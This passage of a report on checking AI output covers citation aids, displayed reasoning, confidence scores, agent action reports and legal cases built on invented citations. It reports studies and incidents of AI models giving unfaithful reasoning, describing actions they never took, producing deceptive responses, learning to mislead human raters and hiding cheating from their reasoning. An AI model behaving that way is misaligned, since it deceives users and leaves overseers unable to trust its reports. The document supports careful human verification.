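While these tests measure the tools, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, measured what people do with the evidence. They asked 162 members of the American public to check 15 AI-generated answers each. The answers covered details in three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had replaced some of the answers with plausible false ones, so that 30% were wrong on average.

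Each participant had one of three aids. One group could open and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most significant words with the answer. The last group read an explanation by a language model. The researchers told this group that the model was a different AI that would check the answer, but they had instructed it to justify the answer. It still sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

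| Aid | Time per answer | Answers accepted (70% were right) | Correct judgements | Wrong answers caught (estimate) | Right answers rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are this report's calculations from the researchers' published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. They agree with the researchers' finding that people with AI explanations were significantly worse at detecting errors than either of the other groups.

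The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and all three groups were about equally confident. But by the estimates above, people who read the AI explanations missed more than half of the errors. They made up for this in overall accuracy by accepting nearly every right answer. The AI explanation was also the quickest, so anyone looking only at accuracy, confidence and speed would choose it.

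People who read the retrieved passages caught more errors than people who had the full article, but they also rejected more correct answers. In both groups, the rate of rejecting wrong answers was about 65 percentage points higher than the rate of rejecting correct ones, so the passages seem to have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This matters more when the tool is usually right. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 answers are wrong and staff behave as these participants did. Staff given passages would miss about 10 errors, compared with 13 for staff given the full article and 30 for staff given AI explanations. But staff given passages would also reject about 150 correct answers, compared with 87 for staff given the full article. Passages would save about three and a half hours of checking compared with the full article, but that saving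 would be lost if each extra rejection took more than three minutes and 20 seconds to sort out. In practice, staff would probably become less suspicious of a tool that is usually right, and would then miss more of its errors.

For simple answers, such as a location, accuracy was much the same with every aid. For answers that combined several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to the animal, people with the full article did better than those with the AI explanation. They also scored higher than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense, since readers can confirm from three paragraphs that a threat belongs on the list but not that the list is complete.

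The participants had no stake in the answers, and professionals might be more careful. But the researchers excluded anyone who didn't open the evidence, and in ordinary use most people don't open it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) observed people using several chatbots and found that they rarely hovered over or clicked on references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were still highly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

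### Dermatologists and supportive-looking sources

Even experts who read the sources may be misled. Chanda and colleagues tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. For each question, the physicians answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own.

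Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and only one of the 46 did worse overall. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the gain may have come from thinking again. The questions also came from the 45.5% for which CORA had classified its evidence as sufficient, so the result doesn't show how physicians would do when the search finds too little evidence.

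What the physicians did next varied greatly with how they rated the citations. The table covers the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right, physician wrong: changed to the right answer | CORA wrong, physician right: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
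| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. They almost always kept their answer when CORA was wrong and its citations looked irrelevant.

The percentages in the right-hand column are imprecise because they rest on only 48 decisions. For the 35%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17 to 53%. More importantly, the study did not assign support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and someone already inclined to change their mind may have read the passages more generously. Difficult questions may also have made physicians less sure of themselves and less able to recognize a weak source. The study therefore shows that perceived support and changes of mind went together, but not how far one caused the other.

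I would still design for the possibility that the effect is real. Chanda and colleagues suggest a plausible cause: a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that settles the question. Telling staff to check the citations does not solve this, because these physicians had read and rated every one.

Evidence can also make people doubt false claims. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a window showing the steps and results of the analysis behind a claim about data. In one online experiment, participants judged correct claims to be more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, participants judged incorrect claims to be less accurate with the citations than with program code or no explanation. The experiments measured impressions, not decisions, but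 they suggest why the kind of source matters. A reader can compare a claim with the result of the calculation behind it, whereas a passage on the same topic may neither confirm nor contradict it.

### What to require of the tool

The tool should show the source passage next to the statement, not just a link to it. People seldom click links, and *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites evidence that they engage more with sources built into the page, for example under a drop-down button. The passage should include its author, its date and enough surrounding text to show any qualification the statement left out. A caseworker would then see immediately that "the mother has stopped drinking" came from the mother in 2019.

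Clicking the passage should open the source at that place, with the passage highlighted. No experiment described here isolates the benefit, but this clearly saves time compared with searching a 200-page file. Highlighting needs care, because a program that highlights only what agrees with the answer will leave contradicting sentences unmarked. In the dermatology study, the program that chose the highlights was not given CORA's answer, so it could not favour it. Buyers can ask for the same arrangement.

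The tool should mark statements that have no supporting source instead of citing the nearest match. In the dermatology study, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found a supportive citation, but 65.8% of the time when they did not. A missing source is therefore a useful warning that a statement may be wrong, and citing a loosely related source hides that warning. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes one such tool, which points lawyers to unsupported claims and omissions in a summary.

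The marking will contain mistakes. Fang and colleagues consider current AI tools helpful for detecting invented references but not yet able to verify that a source supports a claim, so staff should not assume that an unmarked statement has been checked. Chanda and colleagues also propose warning users when the search found little, and indicating whether a source proves the answer or is only on the same subject. They present these as ideas to test, and institutions should treat them as such.

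The tool should also list what it searched and what it could not read. Some documents, such as laws and risk assessments, are replaced over time, so the tool should flag any source that has a newer version.

When an answer combines many parts of a document, staff need access to the whole document, because a few passages cannot show what the answer left out. They can open a short report and read it, but a thirty-year case file is too long for that. A practical substitute is to let staff search the file themselves and see every note on a subject in date order, including notes the tool did not use.

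## Showing reasoning, confidence and actions taken

Source passages help staff check statements that somebody has already written down. They are less useful for checking a conclusion the tool reached itself, such as a forecast or a diagnosis, or the work of an agent that has spent an hour changing files. In those cases, tools often show their reasoning steps, a level of confidence or a list of actions. These are also output from the tool, so they can be as fluent and as wrong as the answer they accompany.

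### Explanations that allow a test

Suppose a tool rates a family's risk as moderate and gives the reason as "engagement with services has been inconsistent". That phrase is too vague for the caseworker to check. If the tool instead reports that the mother missed 4 of 11 appointments since January and lists the dates, the caseworker can look them up. The dates don't prove the rating, since someone still has to judge what the missed appointments mean.

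In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on the sentiment of reviews and on logic questions. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. However, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that highlighting a path through a maze reduced over-reliance when it made checking the AI's answer much less work than solving the maze.

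*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation helps someone decide a case only as far as it lets them verify the answer, which would account for both results. The paper lists 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and in 21 of those the person and the AI together did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In the other three, which include both of Bansal's tasks, the pair did better, but they also did so when the AI gave only its answers and confidence scores. In all five comparisons where the explanation did allow verification, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone.

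That split looks suspiciously neat, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, which are easier to verify than most office work. Even with a maze, a drawn path can prove that a route exists, but a faulty path does not prove that there is none.

### What displayed reasoning does to people's judgement

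Many current tools display reasoning, the step-by-step text a model presents as its way to an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this text helps people who cannot solve the problem themselves. The researchers recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each one eight answers to hard science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers, and half were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

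| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and accepted many more right ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, a rough measure of how well people told them apart, was 21 points for both the full reasoning and the two-sided explanation, compared with 6 points for no explanation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusions that displayed reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation improved their judgement.

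The two-sided explanation had the lowest rate of accepted errors, which matters most when errors have serious consequences. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven judgements and could easily be chance. The two-sided format is promising enough to try, and the one-sided argument looks like the worst choice. In the CSIRO experiment, too, people who read one-sided AI explanations missed more errors.

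Participants' ratings were a misleading guide to which explanations helped them judge answers correctly. They rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the full reasoning in only 57%. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. They may have judged better in the second case because muddled reasoning often came with a wrong answer. A supplier who tidies the reasoning to please users could therefore remove a useful warning.

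Experienced professionals show a similar pattern. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice as a short diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the short diagnosis.

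Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit of the step-by-step format to radiologists spotting errors in the reasoning, but the radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time with that format and 25.0 to 30.6% of the time with the short diagnosis. Their response to correct advice differed more, and they followed it somewhat more often when they saw the steps. The step-by-step advice was also more accurate, with 16 of 20 diagnoses right instead of 15, and one extra correct diagnosis could by itself raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 points. In the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice still favoured it (p = 0.016), so the benefit may be real, but it probably didn't come from catching more mistakes.

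The list of five diagnoses did the most harm. When its top suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it 63 to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so physicians stop considering anything else. A tool that lists alternatives therefore still needs to show the evidence against its top suggestion.

The format of the reasoning can also affect whether people notice errors in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats and placed one error in each of 42 samples. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller questions, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. They also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred. The comparison isn't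 perfectly even, because the factual questions had errors in only two of the six formats, and the other tasks were arithmetic and logic puzzles. The results are still a reason to test layouts with deliberate errors before choosing the one that staff like.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which also tested people on flawed reasoning, found that omitted steps were the hardest errors to detect and that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. Virk and Liu's marketing professionals also had trouble detecting omissions in sales analyses. Staff can partly compensate by writing down what a sound answer must take into account before they open the explanation.

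### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

Fok and Weld think someone deciding a single case has little need to know whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its answer. That is true when the reader can check every step, as with a proof, which is correct however someone found it. A caseworker reading why a family received a "moderate" rating usually can't check every step, so they treat the explanation as evidence of what the tool took into account. If the family's postcode drove the rating but the explanation mentions only missed appointments, the caseworker will misunderstand the tool even if every sentence is true.

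A model writes its reasoning first, then generates the answer with that reasoning as part of its input. The reasoning can influence the answer, but so can anything else in the input, and nothing forces the model to mention those other influences. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) demonstrated this by giving models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations gave other reasons.

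In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measured the effect in models trained to reason at length. They put hints in questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Those models are now old, and OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) reported more encouraging results for newer ones. Automated monitors detected misbehaviour better when they had the model's reasoning than when they had only its actions and answers.

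Office staff usually don't see the text those monitors use. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the reasoning. Summarizing is another step where details can be lost.

Staff don't need access to the model's internals to check the displayed reasoning for omissions. They can change a detail that should not matter, such as the postcode, and run the request again several times, because answers also vary by chance. If the rating changes consistently but the reasoning never mentions the postcode, the reasoning has left out something that affected the rating.

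### Confidence and calibration

A tool is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers marked 90% sure, about 90 should be right. If only 70 are, the tool is overconfident.

Calibration alone does not tell staff where the errors are. Imagine two tools that each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong. One marks every answer 90% sure. The other divides its answers into two groups:

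| Tool | Answers | Stated confidence | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| Divided | 800 | 98% | 16 |
| Divided | 200 | 58% | 84 |

Both tools are perfectly calibrated. If staff have time to check 200 answers, they will find about 20 errors with the uniform tool. With the divided tool, they can check the 200 doubtful answers, which contain 84 errors. An institution should therefore ask a supplier what share of errors falls among the low-confidence answers, as well as whether the percentages are accurate.

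It also matters whether the percentage refers to one statement or the whole summary. If a summary contains ten statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. A caseworker cannot tell from a single score at the top of the page which sentence to check.

Developers can produce a confidence score by using the probabilities the model computes for its words, asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage, generating several answers and counting how many agree, or having other models rate the answer. None of these methods checks the answer against the facts of the case, so a mistake that a model makes every time can receive a high score. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models are often overconfident when asked for a percentage, particularly on specialised subjects.

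Confidence scores are least dependable on unusual cases. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models' recommendations carried the same numeric confidence for patients unlike those in their training as for textbook cases. A supplier's test on common cases is therefore weak evidence of how dependable the scores are on rare ones. An office can test the scores on its own cases by counting how many answers marked 90% are right. With 100 such answers the check is only rough, because even a perfectly calibrated tool would usually get anywhere from 84 to 96 right.

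### Numbers and wording

Numerical confidence scores are precise and easy to test, but they don't necessarily improve people's decisions. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), which Palod and colleagues summarise, the scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. People still could not tell which answers with the same score were wrong. The scores would help more if they were used to send doubtful cases to someone who could check them.

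Most chatbots express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the search engine's answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

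Words such as "probably" mean different things to different readers, and an office can't check them against results until it agrees on what they mean. Attaching the same phrase to every answer is also no better than showing 90% confidence for every answer. A short, fixed vocabulary, with each term tied to a measured accuracy rate, would avoid both problems.

### The trial with 72 physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial led from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is the most direct test of colours on professionals. It followed *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which physicians with AI training received erroneous or error-free advice. In the new trial, 72 physicians evaluated six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation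 for each. The researchers put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations.

Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a confidence rating with a traffic light. According to the registration reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and a program averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange from that accuracy up to just under 100%, and green at 100%.

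Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to Syfrah (2026), a site that republishes trial records, the most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable one earned 9, while each plausible diagnosis or correct finding earned one. The difference therefore mainly reflects the quality of the final diagnosis.

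This is good evidence that the package helped, though the interval includes a very small benefit. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the stated accuracy, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The 7.6-point gain also combines all six cases, so part of it may come from greater confidence in sound advice rather than from catching flawed advice.

The errors were also artificial. Other models have a fair chance of detecting a change that researchers make to a recommendation. But GPT-5.1 may rate its own errors as correct, and the other two models may do the same if they share its weakness. A hospital that wants to copy the design should first collect its tool's real mistakes and check how many get a red or orange light.

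### Highlighting doubtful passages

A traffic light applies to a whole answer, while highlighting can direct staff to a particular sentence in a long document. Accenture, a consulting firm, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested highlighting with 140 of the firm's research professionals, who had 70 hours to write two company summaries using ChatGPT's output. According to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, orange marked statements that might be untrue, blue marked parts of the request that the output had left out, and purple marked text that matched the request or available data.

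*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) compares a group that saw highlighting in three colours, a group that saw only the two colours marking errors and omissions, and a group that saw no highlighting. It reports that full highlighting helped users detect errors and omissions but made the task take longer, and that two colours gave the better balance. The researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, likewise reports higher accuracy without a significant increase in time.

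Stackpole and Chakraborty give no figures for how many errors each group caught, so an institution can't use their accounts to estimate a detection rate. Chakraborty is also chief responsible AI officer at Accenture, which developed the tool. The blue marks are still worth copying, because readers are bad at noticing omissions and a program can compare the request with the output.

All three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they were more aware of the errors to look for. Those who had help did not report learning more than those who didn't, so a satisfaction survey is a poor test of highlighting. Chakraborty also takes the similar answers as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot errors, but the answers alone don't show this.

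False highlights also do harm. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, teachers marked identical papers accompanied by different reports from an AI-writing detector. Some reports highlighted ordinary, faultless sentences in red. Teachers who saw the red marks gave lower scores for language, even when the report gave a low estimate of how much AI had written. A caseworker could likewise doubt a true statement about a family because a program highlighted it.

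The opposite danger is that staff stop noticing the colours. Renée Gosline, the MIT researcher behind the Accenture experiment, told UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction* that people quickly get used to such cues, so organisations have to change them over time. Changing what the colours mean would confuse people, though, so it seems safer to keep the meanings fixed and highlight only passages where checks often find a problem.

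### What an agent should report

An agent leaves more to check than a text. It may have opened hundreds of documents and changed some of them, and the colleague who takes over sees only the result. Suppose a council's agent prepares a history of one child's injuries. A useful report would look like this:

| The report should state | Example |
|---|---|
| What someone asked for | "List every recorded injury since 2015, with date and source" |
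| What the agent opened | 212 of the 230 documents in the case folder, and no other folder |
| What it changed | Created one file and renamed two duplicate scans |
| What failed | 18 scanned letters were unreadable |
| What it assumed | "J." in the 2017 notes means this child, not her brother |
| What it did not check | Whether the dates in school letters match hospital records |

The report should quote the request word for word, because a paraphrase may contain the misunderstanding. It should also give the old names of the renamed files so that someone can undo the change. The failures and assumptions should be at the top so that the colleague knows to begin with the 18 letters and the question of who "J." is.

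The list of files an agent opened or changed, and of operations that failed, should come from a log kept by an ordinary program. If the model writes this list itself, it may describe a search that never took place. Only the model can list its assumptions, and no log can show that this list is complete. Assumptions deserve particular attention because unverified assumptions about the data were the most common mistake in the study of data-analysis agents mentioned earlier.

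A log of every operation can contain thousands of entries for an hour's work, and a caseworker has no use for most of them. It is more sensible to give the caseworker a one-page report in which each claim about an action links to the log entry that records it.

### What developers ask of their models

Large AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) tells models not to mislead users, either by making false statements or by withholding something important. Models should also be open about their confidence and their actions, especially when they cannot complete part of a task. The Model Spec ranks a confident right answer as best, a confident wrong answer as worst, and no answer as better than a hedged wrong one.

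Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Its standards for professional work include honesty about what Claude did and did not do and about any mistakes. The constitution also forbids Claude from passing off deliberately weaker work as a full effort. It says the reasoning Claude displays should reflect what actually drives its behaviour, which goes further than most promises made to users.

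These documents describe the behaviour developers are training for, but they don't guarantee it. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often described actions it had not taken, such as running code on a laptop it did not have. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses were deceptive in conversations representative of ordinary use, down from 4.8% for o3. OpenAI measured these rates itself, and both models have since had successors. At a rate of 2.1%, an office that gives a tool 500 tasks a week would receive about ten deceptive responses in that time.

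OpenAI has also tried training a model to report on itself separately, in a method it called "confessions" (December 2025). The model first answers, then writes a second text that lists its instructions and states whether it followed them. Training rewards the second text only for honesty, so admitting a fault does not lower the score for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. The method is better at revealing deliberate shortcuts than honest mistakes, because a model cannot report an error it has not detected. For example, an agent that confused the child with her brother would report that it had followed its instructions.

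### Training for approval and training for checking

Training helps explain why AI models' errors can be so convincing. In a common method, people compare answers and choose the ones they prefer, and developers train the model to produce more answers like those. If people cannot tell that an answer is wrong, they may prefer it because it sounds right.

Wen and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method just described). People had three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions or programming problems. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The time limit resembles the conditions under which busy staff check a document.

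In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used GPT-4o model because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that kept this behaviour in check.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. A large model solved school mathematics problems, and a smaller one judged whether each solution was right. Training rewarded the large model for getting the small model to accept correct solutions in some rounds and wrong ones in others. The small model became better at rejecting the misleading solutions. As training progressed, people with limited time also checked the solutions meant to be helpful more accurately.

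The method produced readable solutions, but fewer correct ones than training for correctness alone. It also needs problems with known answers, which school mathematics has and a thirty-year case file does not, because otherwise nobody can tell which convincing solutions to reward.

Later work made developers cautious about applying similar pressure to the reasoning itself. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that when training penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Training the reasoning to look good may make it less informative. This is one argument for leaving the raw reasoning alone and giving users a separate explanation, although developers would then need separate evidence that the explanation is credible.

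Another approach is to change how tests score uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right then scores higher on average by guessing. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. An institution can use such a rule when it compares tools, and set the penalty according to how much harm a missed error would do in its work.

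It should also be careful with the feedback it sends to suppliers. If hurried staff give a thumbs-up to summaries they have not checked, and the supplier trains on those ratings, the model learns from the same kind of judgement that misled people in Wen's experiment. Corrections made after someone has opened the file take longer to collect, but training on them rewards the tool for being right.

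## Checking an output before using it

Source links and action logs make checking quicker, but a person still has to do it, often alone and on a deadline. Deciding what to check before judging whether the draft looks right works better than the natural approach of reading it and looking into whatever seems odd.

### What people say they do

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 American adults that Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit advertising body, ran in May 2025. Respondents answered an open question about whether, why and how they check AI results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who always do. A quarter said they compare results with other sources, such as a search engine. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or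 contradicts what they already know. That figure is probably too low, because people had to mention suspicion without being asked about it.

The 75% figure is probably too high as a guide to behaviour at work, because it includes people who check only occasionally and relies on self-reports. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. Both figures can be true, since the same person may check at some times and not at others.

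Suspicion is a poor guide to what needs checking when false sentences are written in the same style as true ones. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors and 8 of them look odd. Someone who checks only what looks odd can catch at most 8, however careful they are. They also get no sign that they are missing the other 12, because every error they find is one that looked odd. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and about two thirds had come across hallucinations. Over half of that group had recognised them by the poor quality of the content, but these answers cover only the errors people noticed.

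Better tools may make the problem worse if they eliminate the obvious errors first, because the remaining errors are the ones that don't make users suspicious. Kelley and colleagues are similarly concerned that users who check an output only when something looks suspicious may skip the check when all the errors are hard to spot.

Their survey also tested the notices that suppliers put beside AI output, by asking respondents to mark the words they liked or disliked in sample texts. "Verify the results" drew about four favourable marks for each unfavourable one, and "AI can make mistakes" only about one and a half. Most people already knew that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know how to check. The exercise measured what people like to read, not whether they then check anything, so it is weak evidence for any particular wording. Still, there is no harm in an institution naming the specific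 check in its own notice, such as "Compare every dose with the prescription" for nurses.

### Five steps at the desk

Before opening a one-page summary of a family's file, the caseworker spends two minutes listing what any summary of such a file has to cover, such as injuries, court orders, who lives in the home and any mention of suicide. They should write the list first because readers easily assume that a fluent summary covers everything that matters. They will need the list at the third step.

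1. Mark the statements that matter. A statement matters if the caseworker would act differently were it false. Names, dates, doses, sums of money and quotations often qualify, and so do words like "never" and "all". A page of 30 sentences might have eight such statements.
2. Check each marked statement against a source the tool did not write. For the caseworker this is the original note, opened in the records system.
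3. Look for what is missing, using the list.
4. Recompute anything that results from a calculation, including ages, intervals and totals.
5. Decide whether to use the output, correct it or discard it, and note what was checked.

The fourth step catches errors that the second one misses. Suppose the summary lists three injuries to a child, "all before the age of four". The notes give her date of birth as 12 May 2016 and date the injuries to June 2018, January 2020 and August 2020. The number of injuries and every date are right, but she was already four when the last one happened.

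The note at the end can be two lines long: "Checked injuries, court orders and household against case notes, 6 November. Did not check school letters or the 18 unreadable scans." If it said only "checked", the next reader would assume the caseworker had looked at everything.

If time runs out, the caseworker should delete the statements they could not check or label them as unchecked. A serious error is also a reason to check more of the output. If one injury has the wrong date, the caseworker should check every date on the page, including those they had not marked, because whatever caused the mistake may have affected the others.

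### Corrections are new output

A tool that corrects its own draft may introduce new errors, so staff have to check the correction too. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a brief with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. A law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on AI in legal practice.

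The clerk's check had worked. The lawyer should then have gone to the court decisions and copied out the real words, which would also have shown him whether they still supported his argument. In a similar case, Masnick reported on the technology site Techdirt in June 2026 that lawyers for an American campaign group had filed a corrected brief with more fake cases in it.

### Why omissions escape the reader

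A reader who checks only the sentences in a summary can miss what the tool left out. If the tool omitted a hospital visit, the reader can verify every line, find all of them true and still not know about the visit. Reading the summary more carefully doesn't help, because nothing in it shows that the visit is missing.

A caseworker can find false statements in a summary by tracing each statement back to the case file, but finding omissions requires starting from the file. The caseworker searches it for "hospital", "fracture" or "police" and checks whether each important result appears in the summary. They can also open a few documents that nearly always matter, such as the latest court order and the last risk assessment, and look for their main points in the summary.

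This search misses handwriting, misspellings and entries where a worker wrote "A&E" instead of "hospital". The list made beforehand contains only what the caseworker thought of. Someone who knows the family will write a better list than a newcomer, but a newcomer could ask the previous worker which three events they would never leave out. That takes five minutes and doesn't depend on the tool.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points that the client didn't need to concede. Citation checks can't find these mistakes. According to Hicks, catching them takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

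### Why another AI review is not an independent check

The defendant's lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, never checked the citations in his brief himself. By his own account, he found the cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), a law firm's account of the rulings, reports that 14 of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and he then submitted a proposed reply brief with one more.

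Three effective, independent reviews would have left few false cases, but 14 remained. If each review had caught half of the false cases that reached it, there would have been about 112 at the start, nearly twice as many cases as the brief cited in total. Either the reviews caught very little or they kept missing the same errors. Counsel may also have asked for better prose rather than a check of the citations.

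A model without access to a legal database can only compare a citation with the patterns it learned in training. A second model may therefore accept an invented name that was probable enough for the first to write. Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. An institution would have to measure how often two models share an error on its own work. Until it has, it should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

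The same problem arises when someone asks the tool for its source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made invented citations famous, the court and the opposing side questioned cases cited in a brief, and the lawyers who had filed it submitted copies of the decisions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that ChatGPT had generated the copies too.

A check is independent when it uses evidence the tool did not produce. A model can take part in this kind of check. The Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, lets users connect their AI assistant to CourtListener, its free collection of court records, so that the assistant can look up real cases. The court record is then the independent evidence, and the lawyer should open it.

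It is easy to be wrong about whether a tool is checking its own output. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations by itself. It didn't, and nonexistent authorities appeared across eight court filings. A simple test would be to give the platform a made-up citation. If the platform accepts it, it is not doing the check, but flagging one fake citation does not prove that it would catch others.

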